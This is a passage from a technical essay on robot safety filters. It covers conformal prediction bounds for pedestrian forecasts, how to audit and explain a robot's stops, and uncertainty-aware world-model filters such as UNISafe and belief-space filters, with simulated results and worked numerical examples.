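At each time step, a neural network forecasts where every nearby agent will be over the next $H$ steps. The system also simulates where the planner would take the robot over the same period. A second neural network, the filter itself, takes in the forecasts, the planner's path and the error bounds, and outputs new controls for the next $H$ steps. Strawn and colleagues trained it to solve this problem:

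$$\min \sum_{h=1}^{H}\lVert \bar x_{t+h}-\hat x_{t+h}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert \bar\tau^{\,j}_{t+h}-\hat x_{t+h}\rVert \ge C_h+\epsilon \ \text{ for every step } h \text{ and agent } j$$

Here $\bar x$ is the planner's path, $\hat x$ the filter's path, $\bar\tau^{\,j}$ the forecast position of agent $j$, $C_h$ the error bound for forecasts $h$ steps ahead, and $\epsilon$ a minimum distance that the designer chooses. The filter's path should stay as close as possible to the planner's while remaining at least $C_h+\epsilon$ from every forecast position. The robot executes the first new control, takes new measurements and starts again.

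The constraint works because of the triangle inequality. If the robot stays $C_h+\epsilon$ from a person's forecast position, and the forecast is wrong by at most $C_h$, the robot is still at least $\epsilon$ from the person.

### What happened in simulation

Strawn and colleagues tested the filter in the Collision Avoidance Gym, a simulator in which several agents cross a shared space to reach their goals. The robot met two, four or six other agents, all following a learned policy that imitates socially acceptable walking. For each crowd size, they simulated 20,000 training trajectories, half for the forecasting network and half for the filter, and another 1,000 for calibration. They set $\delta$ to 0.01 and the minimum distance to 0.5.

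They paired the filter with two planners. GA3C-CADRL is a learned planner that moves quickly and takes more risks. ORCA is a more cautious rule-based planner that assumes everyone else is also trying to avoid collisions. These are the results of 1,000 runs with four other agents:

| Planner | Collisions | Runs that timed out | Average time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA3C-CADRL alone | 49 | 14 | 7.5 s |
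| GA3C-CADRL with filter | 10 | 8 | 8.3 s |
| ORCA alone | 3 | 27 | 8.7 s |
| ORCA with filter | 2 | 15 | 8.4 s |

The filter cut the learned planner's collisions by about 80% and added 0.8 seconds to the average trip. With ORCA, there were too few collisions to compare, but the robot got stuck less often when the filter was on. With a version of the filter that assumed errors follow a bell curve, the robot stayed an average of 3.9 metres from other agents instead of 3.1, and took about ten seconds to reach the goal.

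Ten collisions in 1,000 runs matches the chosen tolerance of 1%. But with so few collisions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%, and all the pedestrians were simulated.

The published settings are not quite consistent. With $\delta=0.01$, $T=80$ and one error from each of 1,000 calibration trajectories, the formula gives rank 1,001, which is the infinite entry. A finite bound would need at least 7,999 trajectories, yet the researchers plot finite bounds. They may have taken several errors from each trajectory, although errors from the same walk are not independent, or they may have divided by something smaller than 80. Lindemann and colleagues openly made a similar compromise, setting $T$ to 30 for a driving simulation with 60 steps per run because they had limited calibration data. An auditor who receives only the bounds cannot detect such choices, so the company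 would also have to hand over $n$, $T$ and the rank.

### One refused gap, explained twice

The numbers in this example are invented. A delivery robot crosses a plaza in ten time steps, so $T=10$. The company has 1,999 calibration recordings and accepts a tolerance of $\delta=0.05$ per crossing. The rank is $\lceil 2{,}000\times 0.995\rceil = 1{,}990$. The 1,990th smallest error for forecasts one second ahead is 0.62 metres, and the minimum distance is 0.50 metres, so the robot must stay at least 1.12 metres from where the software forecasts a pedestrian. The planner proposes a path that would pass 1.00 metre from a forecast position, and the filter rejects it.

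Now suppose the company accepts a tolerance of $\delta=0.20$. The rank falls to $\lceil 2{,}000\times 0.98\rceil = 1{,}960$. If the error at that rank is 0.45 metres, the robot needs only 0.95 metres and the filter allows the path. The pedestrian, the forecast and the proposed path are the same in both cases.

With the stricter setting, an engineer could receive this explanation:

> The planner's path would have passed 1.00 m from pedestrian 3's forecast position one second ahead. The filter required 1.12 m, which is a 0.50 m minimum plus a 0.62 m error bound. The bound is the 1,990th smallest of 1,999 calibration errors, based on a tolerance of 5% over ten steps. At a tolerance of 20%, the filter would have accepted the path.

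The pedestrian could receive this one:

> The robot stopped because its path would have taken it about a metre from where it predicted you would be. People don't always walk where it predicts, so the company makes it leave a little more room than that.

Mentioning the company matters because the pedestrian might otherwise conclude that one metre is dangerous in itself, when someone chose a tolerance of 5% and could have chosen another. The minimum distance and the length of a run are also choices. If the company counts the plaza and the street beyond it as one run of 50 steps, each step's tolerance drops to 0.1%, the rank rises to 1,998 and the required gap probably grows.

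Sometimes the robot stops because the company has too little data. At a tolerance of 5% over ten steps, the company needs at least 199 calibration examples. With only 198, the formula selects the entry at rank 199, which is infinite, so no path past a pedestrian can satisfy the constraint. The correct explanation would be that the company had not collected enough recordings for the tolerance it wanted. At the looser tolerance, 49 examples would be enough.

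### The proposal to log, audit and display the bounds

Strawn and Sokol suggest that companies could log the error bounds in a database, share them with operators and auditors, and display them to pedestrians near the robot. Operators or auditors could set the tolerance $\delta$, and others could argue for a stricter one. After a crash, investigators could use the filter's data to see how the robot made its decision, which might help settle who is liable. A passenger who saw the bounds might feel more confident in the vehicle or decide to stop using the service. Strawn and Sokol also want companies to disclose the assumptions behind the filter, and point out that none of this requires a company to reveal how its planner works.

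They made these suggestions in a draft for the 2023 We Robot conference. They warn that nothing is guaranteed if the assumptions fail, and they consider their simulator too simple to certify a vehicle for real roads.

Publishing the tolerance is a good idea because it is a single number that changes what the robot does, and a regulator could compare it across companies that define a run in the same way. Auditing the bounds would also be useful. If a company logs each forecast with its bound and later adds where the person went, an auditor can count the misses. If each bound should hold for 99.5% of forecasts but only 97% held, something has probably changed since calibration, such as the neighbourhood, the season or the software.

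If an auditor changed the tolerance, the bounds would change too. The published procedure trains the filter network on one set of bounds, so the company would probably have to retrain the filter to respect the new ones, though it could leave the planner unchanged.

Displaying the bounds shows how accurate the forecasts have been in general, but not how reliable the forecast is for a particular person. In the 2023 filter, the company calculates the bound before deployment, and it depends on how far ahead the software is forecasting, not on who is in front of the robot. A man walking steadily and a child chasing a ball would therefore have circles of the same size around their forecast positions.

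The same problem affects another of Strawn and Sokol's ideas, using the intervals to flag encounters with high uncertainty. A fixed bound can flag an encounter only afterwards, when the log shows that someone left the circle. To give advance warning, the bound has to change with the situation, or the robot needs a different measure, such as the uncertainty of a world model (a learned model that predicts what will follow from an action).

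The bounds also cover only forecasting errors. If the sensors miss a person, the software makes no forecast and draws no circle, so the display looks the same as it would on an empty sidewalk.

### An average over encounters

The 5% tolerance in the plaza example limits how often at least one forecast error exceeds its bound during a crossing, not how often the robot would hit the pedestrian. Most such errors would be harmless, since the person might have moved away from the robot. The limit is also loose, because adding up the failure chances of separate steps usually overstates the total. Lindemann and colleagues designed bounds to hold for 95% of trajectories, and 498 of 500 test trajectories stayed inside them.

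A more serious difficulty is that the guarantee describes an average over many encounters, which statisticians call marginal coverage. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) points out that people often want to know that a prediction is valid for a given individual. No method can guarantee that exactly without assumptions about how the data arise. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) states that a method that tried to would have to output a trivial prediction set when the features describing each case are continuous. For a robot, that set would be a region too large to be useful.

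The survey *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) makes the same point about robots, that other robots' very good forecasts can offset one robot's poor ones in the average. As with fleet-wide collision rates, the average can also hide a group that fares much worse. In the plaza example, each bound may miss 0.5% of the time. Suppose mobility scooter users make up 1% of the people the robot meets and all the misses involve them. The bound then fails for half the scooter users, even though the guarantee still holds.

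If the robot in the West Hollywood collision had used a filter like this one, calibrated mostly on people walking, Mark Chaney, who was on a scooter, would have learned very little about his own risk from a correct statement of the filter's guarantee. Strawn and Sokol note that forecasts can get much worse for people who behave unlike those in the training and calibration data, and they recommend checking datasets for this kind of bias.

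A company can reduce the problem by calibrating separately for each group. At the stricter tolerance in the example, it would need at least 199 recordings of scooter users, and the robot would have to recognise scooters. *Exposure-Window Online Occupancy Calibration and Learned Backups for Safe Navigation* (Hu, 2026) similarly uses separate bounds for slow and fast obstacles. With separate calibration, the guarantee is an average over a narrower group, which is more relevant to the person asking but still isn't about that person.

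An explanation can stay accurate by describing past results, such as "The robot left more room than it would have needed for 99% of the forecasts we tested." In the example, this statement is true and easy to check. The calculation does not support the claim "There was a 95% chance that you were safe."

### Checking the action the robot executed

Strawn and colleagues turned the distance constraint into a penalty when training the 2023 filter, and the finished network outputs controls. It does not test a path and refuse it, although the plaza example treats the filter as if it did. Their guarantee assumes that the network satisfies the constraint, but they acknowledge that it does so only approximately.

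The network can therefore output a path that passes too close to someone. It can also change a path that was perfectly acceptable, because it imitates the planner imperfectly. A difference between the proposed and executed paths is not enough to show that a pedestrian was the reason. An engineer has to calculate the distances for both paths and compare them with the required gap:

| Proposed path | Executed path | What follows |
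|---|---|---|
| Too close | Far enough | The constraint is a plausible reason for the change |
| Too close | Too close | The filter broke its own constraint, and the guarantee does not apply |
| Far enough | Far enough, but different | The constraint did not require the change, so the cause is probably imperfect imitation |
| Far enough | Too close | The filter made the path worse |

Even in the first row, the match could be a coincidence. The engineer can test this by moving the pedestrian's forecast position further away, rerunning the network and checking whether the robot returns to the planner's path. The test requires a decision record (the state and actions stored at that moment) that also includes the forecasts and bounds.

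*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni et al., 2026) avoids much of this uncertainty by adding an explicit check. Its planner first produces a path under soft constraints, which it can violate for a penalty. A separate step then checks the whole path against the required distances. If the path fails, the system checks a small library of alternatives, such as holding still, slowing down or braking while turning. If none of those passes, the robot brakes anyway and the system records that it could not certify any action. The system also archives every forecast with the bound that applied to it.

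An investigator can use these records to distinguish two kinds of stop that look the same from outside and that many companies would be tempted to call safety stops. The robot may have stopped because stopping passed the check, or because nothing passed, in which case the stop itself might have been unsafe.

In simulated crowds of up to twelve pedestrians, CoCoNav reached its goal in at least 80% of trials and collided in at most 10%, with ten trials per setting. Guo and colleagues also ran it on a four-legged robot. They note that the system's calibration does not account for errors in perception or in the robot's estimate of its own position.

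### When the robot changes how people walk

The 2023 filter also assumes that the robot's actions do not change how other people move. On a sidewalk this is often false. People speed up to get past a robot, step aside or stop to look at it, and recordings made without a robot contain none of this behaviour. Even recordings made with a robot may not help after the company changes how the robot drives. The problem is circular because a new bound changes the robot's path, which changes how people walk and therefore the errors on which the bound depends.

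Strawn and colleagues argue that their robot was unlikely to change other agents' behaviour drastically, and that a small change weakens the guarantee only slightly. To check, they grouped test trajectories by how close agents came to each other. The forecast errors looked nearly identical in the three closer groups but differed somewhat among agents that stayed more than 3.5 metres apart, a group with fewer trajectories. This is reassuring about crowding, but it is only indirect evidence about the robot's influence, because the comparison did not vary the robot's behaviour.

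Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) show in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* how badly the assumption can fail. They simulated a pedestrian who moves away from an approaching car, and deliberately used forecasting software that ignored this reaction. They wanted bounds that would contain the pedestrian's whole path 90% of the time, but the bounds they calibrated without the interaction almost never did. In such a case, the engineer's explanation from the plaza would be false, because nearly every real error would exceed the quoted bound. The pedestrian would not necessarily be in danger, since the simulated pedestrian was moving away from the car.

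Their solution adds an allowance for people's reactions:

$$r_{\text{new}} \ \ge\ q + \beta\,\lVert \pi_{\text{new}}-\pi_{\text{old}}\rVert$$

Here $q$ is the error bound under the robot's current behaviour, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ are its controls before and after an update, and $\beta$ limits how strongly people's paths can change in response. With this allowance, the bounds kept their 90% coverage, and the radius settled at about 0.78 instead of 0.54. An explanation could then include how much of the gap allows for forecast errors and how much for people's reactions to the robot. The weak point is $\beta$, which would be hard to establish on a real sidewalk, although the paper describes a way to estimate it from data.

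The effect is sometimes smaller. In the same paper, a drone flew among five others that had learned to avoid collisions, and even the ordinary methods kept it safe in every test. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) acknowledges the same limit for a belief-space filter, which also uses the robot's changing estimates about the people around it.

*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead simulates how a crowd would react to the robot's current plan, calibrates the bounds on the simulated people, replans and repeats. In tests with ten people, these bounds contained 93% of the paths, compared with 85% for bounds calibrated in advance without a robot. Both were above the required 75%, and the robot reached its goal without a collision in 98 and 99 of 100 cases, respectively. The simulated people used for calibration followed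 the same rules as those in the tests, so the method may do worse with real crowds. Its guarantee also applies only if the repeated planning converges.

### Bounds that change as the robot moves

Another approach is to keep adjusting the bound while the robot operates. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) introduced an early version for robot planning, and Hu uses a particularly simple one:

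$$q \leftarrow q+\eta\,(m-\alpha)$$

$q$ is the filter's assumed limit on obstacles' acceleration, $m$ is the fraction of recent predictions that missed, $\alpha$ is the target for that fraction, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. In one of Hu's simulations, $\alpha$ was 0.01 and $\eta$ was 0.5. If all the predictions in one update miss, the limit rises by 0.495, up to a maximum of 1. Each update without a miss lowers it by only 0.005, so it takes 99 of them to undo the full 0.495 increase.

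These methods do not need exchangeable data, so they can cope when people start behaving differently around the robot. In exchange, they offer a weaker guarantee, which limits the average rate of misses over a long period. Huang and colleagues object that a robot would need a long warm-up before this average meant much. The guarantee for CoCoNav shows why. Over $T$ steps, the fraction in which the robot comes too close to someone is at most

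$$\delta + r_T + \frac{1}{T}\sum (B+N)$$

where $B$ marks steps with an untracked pedestrian and $N$ marks steps with no certified action. The term $r_T$ shrinks to zero as the run gets longer, but slowly. If the constant that controls it is 1, a value chosen here for illustration, $r_T$ is still about 0.20 after 3,000 steps, or one minute at the 50 updates a second of CoCoNav's planner. A passer-by is usually gone well before then.

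The adjustments can also make the bounds too wide. In CoCoNav's tests, the older adaptive method repeatedly produced infinite bounds when conditions changed. In one scenario with eight pedestrians, it took more than 100 seconds on average, compared with 39 for CoCoNav, and never finished within the time limit.

Adaptive bounds complicate explanations because the reason for a stop may lie in an earlier encounter. Suppose a jogger swerves unexpectedly and the bound grows. A few seconds later, the robot will not pass someone at a distance it had accepted a minute before. That person did nothing unusual, and the current forecast may be excellent, so the explanation has to mention the jogger. In CoCoNav, the cause may even be someone else in the same crowd. The system combines the errors for all tracked pedestrians into one bound, so a single erratic walker makes the robot keep further away from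 everyone.

After a collision, an investigator also needs to know which prediction failed. Robots like Hu's usually make a new plan at every step and discard most of the old one. If someone leaves the region predicted for a discarded step, that miss cannot have caused the collision. Hu therefore counts misses during executed steps separately from misses anywhere in a plan.

A collision can happen even when no forecast fails. In one of Hu's two settings, the proof assumes that moving obstacles will not run into a robot that has stopped. Chaney says he hit a robot that had just stopped. A filter built on that assumption could have failed to protect him even if every forecast had stayed within its error bound.

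## Telling a predicted hazard from an unfamiliar situation

A filter with fixed error bounds applies the same bounds to every pedestrian, so its records cannot show whether the robot was trained on situations like the one it faced. Someone explaining a stop needs to know whether the robot's model predicted a collision or the filter blocked the action as a precaution because the model could not predict what would happen.

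Stopping for a predicted hazard and stopping because a situation is unfamiliar call for different responses. If a delivery robot stops because its model predicts that it will hit a pedestrian, the pedestrian can step aside, and an engineer can later compare the prediction with what the person did. If it stops because somebody is crossing on stilts and it was never trained on such a case, stepping aside may not get it moving. The company would have to collect new recordings, keep the robot away from street festivals or have a remote operator take over. Counts of each kind of stop would also help a regulator. A fleet that often stops for predicted collisions may have a planner that chooses paths too close to people. Frequent stops because the models cannot predict what will happen probably mean that the company has sent the fleet somewhere it was not prepared for.

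### Lack of knowledge and chance

A familiar situation can still have an unpredictable outcome. A company might have thousands of recordings of people waiting at a kerb, and its model would still be unable to predict who will step out. This uncertainty, which researchers call aleatoric, comes from chance, and more recordings of the same kind will not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and training on more data reduces it. If an explanation confuses the two, a company could collect more recordings that do not reduce the uncertainty.

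Whether a model can learn to predict a hazard or must treat it as chance depends partly on the robot's sensors. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot arm tilt an opaque bottle that could be empty or full of rice. In 50 trials with a full bottle, a model that used only camera images put the probability of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper did so only once. More video of identical bottles could not have shown the camera-only model which ones were full, so the contents were a matter of chance for that model, but a model with the touch sensor could learn to detect them.

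### A safety filter built on a world model

Many safety filters rely on a formula for danger, such as the distance to the nearest person, but there is no simple formula for a spill or a toppling tower. A latent safety filter, like the one that kept the Skittles in their bag, learns from camera images what failure looks like and uses a world model to predict it. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) introduces UNISafe, a latent safety filter that also measures how unfamiliar a situation is.

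An encoder compresses the camera images and other sensor readings into a list of numbers called the latent state, $z$. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A classifier $\ell(z)$ outputs a positive number for a safe state and a negative number for a failure, which it learns from recordings labelled as safe or failed at each moment. The filter then performs a reachability analysis inside this model:

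$$V(z_t)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z_t)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(z_t),\ \max_{a}V(z_{t+1})\Big\}$$

Here $a$ is an action and $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that makes the calculation converge. The safety value $V$ has the same meaning as in ordinary reachability analysis, with $\ell$ as the margin.

All of this depends on the model's predictions. Seo and colleagues describe a simulated car whose training data never included driving into a certain dangerous area. When the world model predicted what would happen if the car entered that area, it showed the car jumping to a safe place elsewhere. A filter that relies on this prediction lets the car drive in and logs the forecast as safe.

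### Measuring what the model does not know

To detect such cases, Seo and colleagues trained an ensemble of five or ten extra networks to predict the next latent state. The networks learn from the same data, but each starts from different random settings. Their predictions are similar in situations that resemble the training data but can differ elsewhere, because nothing in the data makes them match.

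Each network outputs a spread as well as a best guess. The spread represents chance, while disagreement between the networks represents lack of knowledge. UNISafe separates the two with this formula:

$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\Big)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

$K$ is the number of networks, $p_k$ is the distribution that network $k$ predicts, and $H$ is an entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The first term is the total uncertainty of the pooled predictions. Subtracting the average uncertainty of the individual networks leaves their disagreement, $u$.

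A small case shows what this does. Suppose two networks predict where a pushed cup will stop, with the same spread $\sigma$ but best guesses a distance $d$ apart. With the entropy used in UNISafe, the formula becomes

$$u=\ln\frac{2}{1+e^{-d^2/4\sigma^2}}$$

If both networks have the same best guess, $u$ is zero however wide the spread. If the guesses are 10 centimetres apart and each network has a spread of 10 centimetres, $u$ is only 0.12, because the predictions largely overlap. With a spread of 2.5 centimetres, the same gap gives 0.67. The predictions are then precise but incompatible, which suggests that the data were not enough to determine the correct prediction.

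The filter also needs a threshold $\epsilon$ on disagreement, above which it treats a step as unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues set it by conformal prediction on recordings they had kept out of training. For each of the 30 such recordings in their Jenga experiment, they found the level of disagreement that 90% of its steps did not exceed. They took the 28th smallest of these levels as the threshold. For a new recording from the same source, there is at least a 90% chance that at least 90% of the steps will be within the threshold.

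### Which term is smaller

UNISafe combines the two concerns into a single margin, which replaces $\ell$ in the calculation of the safety value:

$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\}$$

The constant $\kappa$ scales the second term. The margin is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if the disagreement exceeds the threshold, so the filter steers away from both.

The smaller term also identifies the type of reason. In an invented case with $\ell=0.3$, $\kappa=1$, $\epsilon=1.0$ and $u=1.2$, the classifier's term is positive, so the predicted state does not look like a failure. The other term is smaller, at $1\times(1.0-1.2)=-0.2$. The filter triggers because the situation is unfamiliar. If instead $\ell$ were −0.3 and $u$ were 0.4, the other term would be 0.6, and the filter would trigger because of a predicted failure.

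Seo and colleagues designed this margin to control robots and do not claim that it explains their behavior. Using it to explain an intervention is an inference from how the method works. When both terms are negative, which one is smaller can depend on $\kappa$. With $\ell=-0.1$ and $u=1.2$, the unfamiliarity term is smaller if $\kappa$ is 1 but not if it is 0.25. When both are negative, an explanation should therefore give both reasons and add that the failure prediction is less reliable in an unfamiliar situation. When only one term is negative, $\kappa$ does not affect which is smaller.

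The engineer also has to find the right moment. The safety value depends on the worst point in the predicted future, which may lie well beyond the current step. To find it, the engineer starts from the stored latent state, simulates the planner's proposed action followed by fallback actions, and calculates both terms at every step. An invented replay with $\kappa=1$ and $\epsilon=1.0$ might look like this:

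| Steps ahead | $\ell$ | $u$ | $\kappa(\epsilon-u)$ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The critical step is the fourth, and the engineer could report:

> The filter overrode the planner because the proposed action led towards a situation that the model could not predict reliably. The model did not predict a failure, but disagreement four steps ahead reached 1.2, above the limit of 1.0, even with the fallback in control.

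UNISafe runs two checks and intervenes if either fails. One compares the disagreement for the proposed action with $\epsilon$, so a failure there identifies unfamiliarity without a replay. The other tests whether the safety value of the next state is too low. The neural network that estimates this value is trained on the combined margin, so a low value can come from a predicted failure or from unfamiliarity later on, and only a replay can distinguish the two.

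The replay may also find no negative margin, because the filter intervenes slightly above zero to leave a buffer and the network that estimates the value can be wrong. The world model's predictions are also partly random, so an engineer should run the replay several times and report how often it produces the same reason.

Seo and colleagues added a further check for cases where the fallback action is also unfamiliar. If the disagreement for that action exceeds the threshold too, the robot halts, and a person should take over. In the Jenga task, changing the colour of the target block did not trigger a halt, because the model's predictions stayed reliable, but much larger changes to the scene did. Like the stops that CoCoNav could not certify, such a halt may be unsafe.

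### Tests with a car, blocks and a Jenga tower

The simplest tests used a Dubins car, a standard simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. Because the researchers knew its exact dynamics, they could calculate which states were unsafe. In one test, the training data consisted of 1,000 safe drives and no failures, so the dangerous area was entirely unfamiliar. UNISafe correctly identified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. When the researchers raised the threshold by 0.3, it identified only 43% of the unsafe states.

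In another test, the car had to avoid an obstacle. The data contained 1,000 expert drives and 50 random ones. A latent safety filter without the disagreement measure classified 30% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting positions, the car stayed safe 82% of the time with UNISafe and 63% with the other filter. Across all starting positions, though, the two were about equal, at 97% and 98%. Once the data included 500 random drives, the two filters also classified states equally well.

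The disagreement measure therefore helps most when a company has few recordings of danger. If the measure works, the share of a fleet's stops attributed to unfamiliarity should fall as the company gathers data, and a regulator could ask to see whether it does.

The block-plucking task was harder. A simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The researchers ran each filter from 1,000 random starting conditions:

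| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Incomplete | Steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Blind to uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

UNISafe halved the failures, but it intervened on more than a third of all steps. The variant in the last row does not separate randomness from lack of knowledge. It had slightly fewer failures than the standard version but left 28% of runs unfinished. Its explanations would also be worse, because an engineer could mistake ordinary randomness in its numbers for an unfamiliar situation.

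The increase in incomplete runs also depends on the planner. When the researchers replaced the original planner with one trained to imitate demonstrations, UNISafe cut failures from 44% to 15%, but incomplete runs rose from 4% to 28%.

In the hardware test, a robot arm pulled a block from a Jenga tower. The researchers replayed 50 sequences of commands that had previously brought the tower down. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the filter that ignored uncertainty. The blocks always started in nearly the same arrangement, so the test gives little evidence of how well the filter would work on other towers. Seo and colleagues also report how often the filter intervened but not how many interventions came from predicted failures and how many from unfamiliarity, so these experiments don't show how well the smaller term works as an explanation.

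### When the networks agree and are wrong

$\epsilon$ is calibrated only on familiar recordings. This limits how often the filter raises a false alarm in familiar situations, but it doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch any particular share of unfamiliar situations. Seo and colleagues acknowledge this. They also note that predictions can be wrong in situations the filter correctly treats as familiar.

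Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested UNISafe on such errors. They gave a Dubins car a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. An investigator would want to know that the car was going faster than its model predicted, but UNISafe's disagreement measure barely changed and stayed below the threshold until the car hit the obstacle. Cao and Bansal call the ensemble "confidently wrong". A log of that crash would contain neither a predicted hazard nor a sign of unfamiliarity, so an investigator should not treat low disagreement as proof that the model's predictions were accurate.

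Their own filter uses a different signal, the gap between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder then computes from the new camera image:

$$e_t=\lVert z_t-\hat z_t\rVert$$

In the slippery zone this error rose sharply, and the filter intervened in time. The signal supports the more concrete explanation that the robot became cautious because its last few predictions had been wrong. But the method can only react after an error, and it has no formal guarantee of safety.

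Cao and Bansal also found the opposite problem in a simulated task with a robot arm, a globe and a fragile vase. After they introduced errors into the world model, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it flagged so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled. They suggest that the networks' predictions are more likely to differ when a task involves many kinds of contact.

Long replays can make an unfamiliar situation look familiar. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied world models of the type UNISafe uses on four simulated control tasks. In 50-step simulations that started from unfamiliar states, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level of familiar situations, while the error relative to what would really have happened kept growing. The simulated futures had drifted towards states that were common in the training data. An engineer who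 replays an intervention should therefore give more weight to the early steps, because a low value of $u$ near the end may only mean that the simulation has drifted to familiar states.

### What the latent state leaves out

Some hazards are never represented in a model's latent state. Kim and colleagues had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, with a filter that was supposed to lift the pan before the wax overheated. With only an ordinary camera, the filter failed in 17 of 20 trials. With a thermal camera as well, it succeeded every time. An engineer might not find the temperature in the first filter's records, because its model could not reliably represent it. Kim and colleagues also found that training with a thermal camera could help a robot that later worked without one, although the robot became more cautious.

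The encoder can also discard information that the camera captured. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure the effect by sorting recorded cases into groups with similar latent states and actions. Suppose 1,000 of the cases are safe, and 150 of those share a group with at least one dangerous case. A filter that makes one decision per group must refuse at least 15% of the safe actions to catch every dangerous one. Real filters can treat cases in the same group differently, unless their latent states and actions are identical.

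For many of those refusals, the accurate explanation is that the filter could not distinguish the action from a dangerous one. It would be false to say that the action was dangerous. More driving data might not help, and the company may need a better encoder. Of the three designs Mootz and colleagues compared in a navigation task, the one with a separate encoder trained only on safety labels refused the fewest safe actions.

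Even when the latent state contains the right information, its numbers usually aren't labeled with what they represent. In UNISafe's block and Jenga experiments, the latent state had 1,536 numbers, and the classifier had learned only to separate failures from everything else. The classifier could output −0.3 without indicating whether the tower was about to topple or the block was about to fall. Cao and Bansal addressed this in one case by training a network to turn latent states back into images. When their filter intervened, the image of the worst case it had evaluated showed the vase toppling over. A person can understand such a picture immediately, but it is still the output of a learned model and may make the prediction look more certain than it is.

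UNISafe also handles chance poorly, because its safety value averages over possible outcomes. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses this with a filter that searches for the worst plausible outcome. In the paper's example, a robot slides a fried egg onto a plate, and the same movement can succeed or flip the egg depending on how much oil is on the spatula. In hardware tests, the filter reduced failures from 44% to 13%. When it intervenes, the correct explanation may be that the action would probably have worked but could plausibly have failed. This is still a predicted hazard, but a listener would want to know that the filter was guarding against bad luck.

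### Doubt about what someone will do

A robot can be on a familiar street and predict movement well but still be uncertain about what a particular person wants. A belief-space safety filter includes this uncertainty in its calculations. It tracks the positions and speeds of everyone involved, along with a probability for each hypothesis about what the person wants, and updates these probabilities as it observes the person.

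*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* uses the example of a car approaching someone who is crossing a road. The person may be a pedestrian, who moves at up to 2 metres per second along the main direction of travel, or a Segway rider, who can reach 8. There are also nine places the person might be heading for. The filter guards against the worst movement possible under any hypothesis that is still likely enough:

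$$\hat U=\bigcup_{\theta:\ b(\theta)\ge\epsilon_\theta} U_\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is a hypothesis, $b(\theta)$ is its probability, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the level below which the filter ignores it, and $U_\theta$ is the set of movements possible under that hypothesis. For hypotheses about the type of person, $\epsilon_\theta$ is 0.2. If the car gives a 40% probability that the person is riding a Segway, it has to allow for a speed of 8 metres per second and may brake. If the probability drops to 15% a moment later, the filter ignores the Segway hypothesis and the car can continue. The car's estimate of the type of person changed, though the person may have walked at the same steady pace throughout.

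An engineer can test whether doubt caused the braking by removing the Segway hypothesis and running the filter again on the same data. If the car no longer brakes, it originally braked because it had not ruled out a Segway. If it would still have braked for a pedestrian, it braked because it predicted a hazard.

| Reason for the intervention | How an engineer can identify it | What would help | How it can mislead |
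|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted hazard | $\ell$ is negative at the critical step and $u$ is within its limit | A different path, or the person moving away | The model can be wrong in familiar situations |
| Unfamiliar situation | $u$ exceeds its limit at the critical step | New data, a smaller operating area or a remote operator | The networks can agree on a wrong prediction |
| Doubt about intentions | The intervention disappears without the worrying hypothesis | More time to observe, or a clearer signal from the person | The correct hypothesis may not be on the list |

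Modelling uncertainty made the simulated car safer and more likely to complete its task. Over 1,000 trials against a simulated person trying to cause a failure, the car stayed safe in 94.3% and completed its task in 99.8%. With a filter that considered only physical positions, it stayed safe in 77.7% and completed its task in 37.6%. The person had learned to move ambiguously, which kept the car's probabilities close to equal and delayed its judgement.

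After a failure, an investigator can also ask whether the car predicted the person's movements wrongly or the filter failed despite a correct prediction. The same paper distinguishes the two by checking whether the person's actual movements stayed within the set $\hat U$. In 20,000 simulated trials there were 438 failures, of which 338 involved a wrong prediction and 100 a correct one. Trials with a wrong prediction failed 71% of the time, compared with about 0.5% for the rest. A company with these results should probably improve its predictions of people before it retrains the filter.

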